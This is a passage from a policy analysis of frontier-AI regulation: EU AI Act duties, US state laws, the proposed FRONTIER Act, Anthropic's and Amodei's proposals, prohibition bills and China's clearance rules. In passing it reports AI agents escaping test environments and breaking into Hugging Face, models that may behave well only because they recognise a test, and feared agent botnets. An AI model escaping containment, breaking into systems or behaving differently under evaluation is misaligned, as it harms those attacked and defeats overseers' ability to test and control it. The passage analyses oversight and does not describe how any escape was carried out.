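A formal report also commits the developer to one account of its testing. If a model later helps someone attack a hospital, investigators can compare what the developer told the regulator with what its tests showed. The hospital's lawyers would no longer have to work out from outside which tests the developer had run. Reporting duties could therefore strengthen lawsuits, the remedy preferred by opponents of mandatory government approval.

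Unlike a licence, binding duties don't make developers wait for approval before releasing a model. Suppose ten developers each want to release six models a year, and officials can examine two models a month. Under licensing, officials would receive 60 applications a year and decide 24, so the backlog would grow by 36 a year unless they hired more staff or checked less carefully. Under reporting duties, all 60 models could come out on schedule, and officials would examine the 24 that worried them most. Some models, however, would already be in use by the time officials examined them.

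Dario Amodei of Anthropic has asked Congress to make developers of powerful models disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risks before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, says large developers and safety advocates both support disclosure and outside audits (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The large developers have an interest in this position because they already publish safety reports, so a duty to publish them would add little to their work and would bind their less careful competitors.

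### The EU's rules, applied to one model

Suppose a Californian company wants to sell a new model in Europe from 1 September 2027. Training will take 5×10^25 operations on a cluster that performs 5×10^18 operations per second, so the run will last about 116 days. The company approves the run on 1 February and starts it on 1 March.

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This model will pass that threshold after about 23 days, but the developer must notify the European Commission sooner. Article 52 gives it two weeks from when the model meets the threshold or the developer knows that it will, and a company that has reserved the computing power already knows. The developer can argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic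 risk despite its size, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also place a smaller model in the same category because of its abilities or its number of users.

Article 55 lists the main duties for such models, which apply in addition to the copyright duties for all general-purpose models. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from intruders.

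The Act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. The chapter on safety requires signatories to assess every such model for four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when they have searched and found nobody suitable.

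For the imagined model, the Act and the Code would produce this calendar:

| Date in 2027 | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February | Last day to notify the Commission | Article 52 |
| 15 March | Last day to adopt a safety framework, which the AI Office must receive within five business days | Code |
| 24 March | Training passes 10^25 operations | Article 51 |
| 24 June | Training ends | – |
| 1 September | Release, and the normal deadline for the safety report on the model | Code |
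| 22 September | Latest date for the full report, if the AI Office had an interim one by release | Code |

The safety report explains how the company tested the model, what it found and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The Commission's AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the company releases the model. If an official reads it on 2 September and thinks the tests were poor, customers will already have been using the model for a day.

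The Code sets deadlines for a company's first report on any serious incident after release. The company has two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine, as for the copyright duties, is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million, for a misleading answer to a request for information as well as for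 a dangerous model.

The Commission's powers before 1 September are less clear. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, says it can evaluate models before release. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, and a company could argue that the exemption covers an unreleased model.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

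The AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to compel answers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the office had asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored the models after release.

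The Commission sharpened its language in September, after more news about escaped agents. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents.

So far the EU's AI Office has only asked questions. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the office had contacted OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. On 6 November it asked both companies how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which incidents had affected Europe. It received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December,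 Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. It has not found a violation or fined anyone.

Virkkunen says that enforcement always starts with requests for information. Five months isn't long for a regulator investigating two large companies, but it is a long time in the AI industry. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, while the Commission was still working out what the company's earlier models had done in July.

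The reporting system also had gaps. Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents to the AI Office as the Act requires. But she admits in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A penalty can't make a company report an incident it hasn't noticed, so a law would have to require monitoring good enough to notice it. That requirement is harder to write and more expensive to check.

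It is disputed whether the Act covers the July incidents. The agents were being tested, and some lawyers think the testing exemption protects the companies. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules don't apply during testing but thinks they start to apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest instead treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

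Under the official's reading, a company would have no duties to the EU over a dangerous test unless the test went wrong, in which case it would be treated as having had them from the start. A court may not accept that reading. But if the lawyers are right, the EU's safety rules do not cover the period in which the worst known incidents of 2026 happened.

The Commission may also hold back for political reasons, since President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and both companies under scrutiny are American.

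### The American states and South Korea

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closer to covering internal use. Every three months, unless they agree on another schedule, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It also protects employees who report such dangers.

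New York's RAISE Act is similar but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is much broader. It covers subjects ranging from the labelling of AI-generated images to systems used in hospitals, and only one part deals with very large models.

| Law | Trigger | Due by release | Incident reports | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
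| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Public report on the model; large developers add their risk assessments | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | Similar public report | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
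| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 operations, plus tests of how advanced and influential the model is | No separate report; the developer manages risks throughout the model's life and sends the results to the science ministry | Developer must have a system for handling incidents | 30 million won, about $20,000 |

Illinois's SB 315 requires a yearly audit by an independent organisation from 2028, which the other two states do not require. Until then, American officials will mostly have to take a developer's word that it followed its own safety plan, unless an employee contradicts it.

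Only the European fine, of the four, is large enough to affect a leading developer's budget. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. South Korea's fine would barely cover an engineer's salary for a month, and the government promised not to impose fines in the first year. The other laws therefore depend on companies worrying about their reputation or about how a false report would hurt them in a later lawsuit.

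Even modest duties meet strong resistance. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed requiring developers above the same 10^26 threshold to publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House wrote in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a state House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate.

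### Which models cross the thresholds

Developers rarely publish how much computing they used to train a model, so outsiders estimate it. Common estimates are 2×10^25 operations for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and 4.6×10^26 for xAI's Grok-3 (2025).

| Threshold | GPT-4 | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 (EU) | Above, at 2 times the threshold | Above, at 46 times |
| 10^26 (California, New York, South Korea and the proposed FRONTIER Act) | Below, at one fifth | Above, at 4.6 times |

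The developer of a new model of GPT-4's size would therefore have full safety duties in Europe and none under the American state laws. The same is true for the imagined model, trained with 5×10^25 operations. But later training also counts. If the company improves the model with reinforcement learning that takes another 6×10^25 operations, the total comes to 1.1×10^26, and the American laws apply too.

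Legislators like these thresholds because a developer knows the number before training starts and can't easily dispute it afterwards, not because models become dangerous at 10^26 operations. The thresholds go out of date as methods improve, so it matters who can change them. The Commission can adjust the European threshold in either direction. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the American one but not lower it, although the main risk is that it will soon be too high. If a developer used 8×10^25 operations to train a model with outstanding hacking skills, the official in charge would need Congress to change the law to cover it.

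### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would create similar duties nationwide. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It developed from a 269-page draft they released in June. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites lawyers who found that the draft's rules appeared to draw on the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

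The bill divides developers into three groups, and each group also has the duties of the groups above it in this table.

| Developer | Who belongs | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by release; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly outside audit; register |
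| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in the past three years | Hire a licensed verification organisation for continuous assessment |

A company must pass both financial tests to move up a size category. One with $8 billion in revenue and $6 billion in AI spending over three years would count as large but not very large.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), only the verification organisations need a licence. A large developer must register before it can develop or operate a frontier model, but registration requires little more than the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, plus a fee. The registration section gives officials no power to refuse because they dislike the model. Critics who fear that registration could become a veto, as the James Madison Institute says it did in China, would have to show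 how that could happen under this bill without a new law.

The bill defines a critical incident broadly. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, points out that three of the four triggers require no harm, and one is simply losing control of a model. According to the post, any escape from a test environment would qualify. The bill doesn't define loss of control, so a developer might argue otherwise, but the Hugging Face break-in would be hard to describe as anything but a loss of control.

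Officials could act on far fewer incidents than they would hear about. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophe much as California does, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. A single cyberattack that caused $2 billion of damage would meet the test, but a thousand separate frauds totalling $2 billion would not.

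The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes two kinds of order. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on preliminary evidence, and it would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, renewable only with a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. A company that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day for each violation, and individuals who deliberately disobeyed could face up to ten years in prison, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk.

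This emergency power would protect developers in one respect, because the bill makes section 8 the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June 2026, the government would have found it harder to use an export control directive to take Fable 5 offline for that reason. Under section 8, it would have had to state its grounds and the conditions for lifting the order, and the restriction would have had an end date. The government might have avoided these requirements by giving a different reason, such as espionage.

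The bill's most disputed clause, as introduced, would stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers. Its sponsors aimed the clause at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. Industry wants one set of rules nationwide. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate relies on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is a poor guide to what a few reports from the largest developers would cost.

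Opponents objected that Congress would weaken protection in the states that had acted first. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

Trahan responded on 19 November with a summary of a new version, in which federal law would override state laws only where they protect people less. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she also wants wider incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text.

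Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that a floor raises the question of who decides which law protects people better. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents and the bill gives them three, so the bill would presumably override California's deadline. But if a state combined a slow deadline with unusually strict audits, the answer could depend on whether a judge compared the two laws as a whole or rule by rule. Developers would have to wait for the courts to learn which duties applied, even though a single national rulebook was supposed to prevent that uncertainty.

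The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties in mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, which improves the prospects of the November version, but Trump can still veto it.

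### Whether the reports would tell officials anything

An accurate report can still be useless. Scores on hacking tests depend heavily on how many tokens the testers allow, so a developer could set a low limit, find little and report that truthfully. The FRONTIER Act forbids knowingly false or misleading statements in the report on a new model, but it would be hard to prove that a developer knowingly misled officials by reporting a poor test. Officials would have to know enough about testing to ask about the token limit.

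Holding companies to their own plans can also discourage them from promising much. Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to allow ten days of outside testing before each release, but allows only eight. It may owe a penalty under California's law, while a competitor that promised to test "as appropriate" and spent two days on it has probably complied.

The FRONTIER Act deals with this problem only for the biggest companies. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's case for the bill, an auditor would check whether a large developer had followed its framework, while a verification organisation would judge whether a very large developer's precautions were good enough. The second job is far more useful but also far harder, because the bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two competent experts could easily disagree about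 that.

The developer would also choose and pay its own verification organisation, which would give the organisation an obvious reason to be lenient. To counter this, the bill says an organisation would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the fault and recommended a proper remedy. It would also have to send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes first. These precautions are sensible, but they work best when there are several qualified organisations, and few people outside the developers know how to test a frontier model.

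Employees may be the best check on a misleading report, because they know which tests the company skipped. California protects whistleblowers, and the AI Office has opened a channel for them. The June draft of the American bill also included whistleblower protection, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July summary lists no section on that protection, although the bill would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially.

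### Models that nobody can withdraw

The other main objection concerns open-weight models. If the imagined company published its weights on 1 September 2027, it could send the AI Office its full safety report as late as 22 September. Thousands of people might have copied the model by then. The Commission could fine the company for poor testing and order it to withdraw the model, but the copies would keep working.

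The American bill has a similar weakness. It treats publishing an existing model's weights as a major change that requires a new report, but the report is due at publication, when it is too late for an official to do anything about it.

Legislators could fix the timing without creating a licence by requiring the report on an open-weight model 30 days before the developer publishes the weights. The developer could then publish if nobody objected. But the 30 days would be of limited use unless someone could stop a release that looked dangerous. It is doubtful whether the European Commission can act before a model is on the market, and the US Secretary of Commerce would need evidence of an imminent catastrophe to stop a release. Critics who consider that standard too high want a routine power to block a model that fails its tests.

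## The case for mandatory approval

*Frontier AI Regulation* made an influential early argument for a routine power to refuse a release. Markus Anderljung and more than 20 co-authors, some of them employees of AI companies, published it in July 2023, two months after Altman's Senate testimony. The paper explained why frontier models are hard to deal with after release: dangerous abilities can emerge without warning, developers struggle to prevent misuse once people have the model, and the abilities spread through theft and open publication. It proposed that governments set safety standards, collect information about models and enforce the standards, possibly through licences.

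The argument for approval has four steps:

1. A frontier model could cause harm that is very large and that nobody can undo.
2. Competition punishes a developer that waits until it is confident a model is safe.
3. The developer knows more about the model than the public does, and chooses what to disclose.
4. Someone with no stake in the release must therefore be able to refuse it in advance.

### Testing the premises

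Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has become the best-known advocate of this argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he treats the July break-in at Hugging Face as a warning. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He offers this as a worry rather than a calculation, and accepts that the break-in itself hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

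Some harms would be irreversible. If criminals use a hosted model to steal $10 million a day and the developer withdraws it after 20 days, the losses end at about $200 million. An engineered virus would keep spreading after the developer withdrew the model. This supports mandatory approval that covers a short list of dangers, not everything a model might do wrong. Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, limits the list to cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

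Delay does put a company at a disadvantage to its competitors. In November, Anthropic postponed the pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) of its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead.

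But Anthropic did wait, less than two weeks after its shares began trading. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can reward caution, because other companies become more interested in a safety practice when recruits tell them they chose Anthropic for it.

The competition premise is more convincing when applied to the least careful company. Amodei argues that one company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). If five developers each independently had a 98% chance of keeping a commitment, the chance that at least one would break it would be nearly 10%.

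A national law keeps a company that waits for approval from losing ground only to competitors that the law also binds. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A 90-day delay would use up a quarter to a half of that lead unless Chinese developers slowed down too. The conservative site Hot Air suggests the lead is smaller, citing an index on which a Chinese model from November scores 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra. Amodei would protect the lead by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off remote access to data centres from there. His case for slowing down at home therefore depends partly on those controls working.

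Developers know more about their models than outsiders do. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei acknowledging that, although Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Outsiders also can't check why Anthropic's training was postponed, and some critics suspect that the company missed its schedule and called the delay caution.

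Officials lack the company's knowledge of its model, which is a better argument for giving them access to records and staff than for giving them a veto over its release. A veto adds protection only if officials can recognise a dangerous model.

It's also hard to find a reviewer with no stake in the decision. Officials may own no shares in a developer, but they fear blame, and their superiors may have a quarrel with the company. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes for pages about aligning AI but never discusses how to align the officials who could switch it off. The objection is a little unfair, since Amodei does ask for a defined procedure, but it identifies a real gap in the argument. The premises support letting the government block a model over a few kinds of danger, provided that the law states the grounds and a judge can review the decision.

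### Who has to prove what

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the subcommittee that heard Altman testify in May 2023. Four months later they published a short framework under which an independent body would license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models. Anderljung and colleagues also considered licences for releasing individual models. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026, includes compulsory testing and several ways for a government to block a model. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

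| Design | Text | Burden of proof | Evidence | Time for a decision | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for the developer | Hawley–Blumenthal framework, 2023 | The company shows that it manages risk properly | Details of its models; its procedures for testing, data and incidents; audits | No limit set | No special procedure, so the ordinary courts |
| Approval of each model | Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | The company shows that the model meets safety standards | Risk assessment and outside testing | No limit set | Left to legislators |
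| Mandatory testing with power to block | Anthropic's framework, 2026 | The agency shows a violation, which can include a finding of significant risk | Test results, risk reports and an independent review | No fixed review period; the developer may release unless the agency acts | Fast court review |
| Prohibition until conditions are met | Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 | No company can earn an exemption | None from individual companies | Until the general condition holds | A challenge to the law itself |

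Licensing companies requires few decisions, because only a handful of companies build frontier models. Officials judge whether an applicant has sound procedures, and the Hawley–Blumenthal framework would let them audit it. But a company with good procedures can still train a dangerous model. Officials would then have to threaten to revoke its licence, which would put every service it sells at risk. The company might doubt that they would do something so drastic.

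Officials who approve each model can refuse one without closing the company, but the effect of this power depends heavily on what the law says about delay. If a model can't be released until the office approves it, an understaffed office can keep a harmless model off the market indefinitely. If the law treats a model as approved after 60 days without a response, the office has to find a reason to object in that time, and approval works much like a power to block.

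The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises a similar problem with a plan for compulsory evaluation by CAISI. Under that plan, the evaluators couldn't block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluators missed their deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

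Appeals are also harder when the dispute is about one model. The judge would have to weigh test results that may be secret. If the court took six months to overturn a refusal, competitors would probably have overtaken the model by the time the developer could sell it.

Hawley and Blumenthal later proposed compulsory testing. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025 would forbid developers to release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Developers would not have to pass the tests, so the bill would produce evidence without settling what happens to a model that does badly.

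Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a broad framework for AI in July 2026. According to Crowell & Moring, his SAFE AI Act would have NIST lead a process to test and verify models, and would prohibit software meant to bypass safety controls. How close this comes to mandatory approval depends on whether a developer could sell a model that NIST had not verified.

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Such rules could require only reporting, so the call doesn't by itself commit the company to the licensing that Altman favoured in 2023. A few days later, The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quoted Altman as agreeing with Amodei "that we need to pace the frontier". The progressive news site Common Dreams describes Amodei's plan as more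 detailed than OpenAI's and more explicit about limits.

### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

Until 2026, Anthropic mostly supported transparency laws such as California's. In a June essay, Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a strict law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He thinks Mythos Preview ended that uncertainty for hacking, and that biological risks may soon follow. He now wants models to be tested and audited as aircraft are.

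The June framework covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would publish a report on each substantially more capable model and an overall risk report every six months. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted reports, examine the models, question the company and publish its own view.

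An agency could act on any of four grounds:

- The developer has not completed or published the required documents.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

Only the last ground requires evidence of danger. If a developer gave its evaluator only two days with a model, officials could bar it from releasing further models until it arranged a proper test, without having to prove what that test would find. This is probably the best idea in the framework, because a developer would gain nothing by arranging a poor test. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases.

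Anthropic also lists ways to restrain the agency. Officials might have to sue the developer instead of issuing an order, with temporary measures available for imminent dangers. They would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards. Another option would stop them from acting on their own assessment of risk. This would protect companies from political favouritism, but if the evaluators missed a danger that an intelligence agency knew about, officials could not act on it under this law.

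In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the bill's power to block, which was much narrower than the one Amodei asked for six weeks later.

| | June framework | October draft | November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking | One of the four violations, including a finding of significant risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | Unacceptable risk, or high ability without matching safeguards, even if no disaster is imminent |
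| State laws | Congress may override some of them only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Would override some | Mostly free to be stricter |

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft by saying that it translated the June ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices and didn't include everything the company wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). That doesn't easily explain the difference between a "significant" risk and an "imminent" one. A significant risk can be years off, and officials who must wait until it is imminent have much the same difficulty as under the FRONTIER Act.

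Charlie Bullock of the policy institute LawAI agrees with many of the ideas in Amodei's November essay but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He points out that the October draft is the only federal bill the company has promoted. To test this, he proposes that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

### Amodei's outline of 30 November 2026

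The September essay relied heavily on cooperation. Companies would admit outside evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree, with government help, to limit the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. The November sequel sets out five rules for Congress to impose on companies with models at or near the frontier.

Developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and before they release it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly. One of the OpenAI models in the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased, so this rule would apply in the period before release, which the EU's rules may not cover.

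Under mandatory approval, government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control dangers and other threats to national security. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the authorities could block internal training and use as well as release, under a clear procedure. A veto over training could prevent theft of the weights or an escape during testing, which a veto over release can't.

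The outline would also place evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's. These evaluators could be officials or licensed private experts, and Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. The evaluators could see whether a company's daily practice matched its reports. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to admit such evaluators voluntarily, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says neither company gives them quite as much access as an employee has, because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

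The most unusual rule concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build their successors. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and an agency could extend the wait. Safety research would probably be exempt. Anthropic is trying out a voluntary 14-day wait.

Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. If a developer needs a year to develop each new model, a 90-day wait adds at most a quarter to that time. If AI shortened the cycle to 30 days, the same wait could stretch it to 120 days, four times as long. The rule would slow development only slightly at today's pace, but much more if self-improvement became very fast. The real slowdown would be smaller in both cases, since researchers could keep using older models during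 the wait.

Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thinks the waiting periods are too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. A 120-day cycle would still allow three new generations of models a year, which partly supports his view. The agency's power to extend the wait would partly address his concern if officials used it.

Under the last rule, an agency such as CAISI would set capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each. It could block the training or use of any model that crossed a threshold without those safeguards. Under the June framework, the agency has to show a violation. This rule would shift the burden of proof to the developer, which would in effect have to show that the safeguards on any model that crosses a threshold are good enough.

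Mowshowitz supports testing and risk reports but doubts they will have much effect, because the main developers already test their models and could write reports that reveal little.

Critics on the right argue that the plan favours Anthropic. In August, before this outline appeared, David Sacks called Amodei's idea of federal oversight a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes Sacks predicting that models would wait in line for tests and that big companies would capture the regulator. The complaint about queues fits the November outline better than the June framework, which sets no approval step before release. Compulsory testing by a small number of qualified testers could easily create a queue.

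Hot Air adds that Anthropic's threshold of 10^25 operations is about a hundredth of what today's leading models use, so the rules would reach well beyond the frontier. But under the June framework, a developer must also meet a threshold for revenue or research spending, which exempts most start-ups. Hot Air's other main charge is that Anthropic and its allies built or funded the organisations that would evaluate the models. Anthropic would probably gain something from the plan even if the evaluators were fair, because it already has procedures that its competitors would need to create. But the plan would also let officials stop Anthropic's own training runs, which suggests that the company wants more than to hold back its rivals.

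Amodei tries to limit the advantage to large companies by leaving other remedies in place. He wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Under his proposal, a company that complied with every rule could still be liable for damage it caused by failing to take reasonable care.

### Prohibition until conditions are met

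Sanders and Casar don't think slowing down is enough, so their bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until the federal government has a regulator and comprehensive rules. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation, and to keep operating when a human tries to shut it down.

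Which models the ban covers depends on how many of these criteria a model has to meet. If a model had to meet all of them, the ban might not cover any model on sale today. If meeting one were enough, the ban would cover existing models, since Mythos Preview can break into computer networks and Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems.

Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor, reportedly plans a separate bill for models capable of recursive self-improvement. It would ban these models until a set of federal safeguards is in place, and employees who deployed unauthorised systems would face criminal penalties. Amodei proposes only a waiting period to slow recursive self-improvement.

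One practical advantage of a ban over approval is that officials don't need to predict how each model will behave. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that nobody can yet do this reliably. They fear that under an approval system, companies would continue dangerous work "but now with a stamp of approval". Their objection is most persuasive for the risk of losing control of a model, since a model may behave well because it recognises a test. It is weaker for hacking, where UK AISI's tests have found dangerous abilities before release.

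Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, doesn't want to give up its benefits, and believes developers can build it safely. The Sanders–Casar pause also has no fixed end. If Congress passed the bill and then couldn't agree on the regulations, every developer of advanced AI would have to keep waiting, even one whose models had passed every available test.

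## Official clearance in practice: China and India

None of the American proposals for mandatory approval has become law, but since August 2023 China has cleared chatbots before their public launch. India asked companies to seek permission for some AI models in March 2024 and dropped the request two weeks later.

China's system rests on the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023. The most important of these bodies is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. According to Digital Policy Alert's unofficial translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the first article names national security and the development of AI among the aims. It also bases the Measures on existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress,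 so the regulator didn't have to wait for a general AI law. China still has no such law, although its planning agency promised in July 2026 to speed up the drafting.

### One chatbot's route to the public

The Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research, development and business uses that don't reach the public. If a company in Hangzhou trains a language model and plans to offer it as a chatbot, the Measures don't apply while only its own staff use the model. A factory could also use the model to plan its deliveries without any filing.

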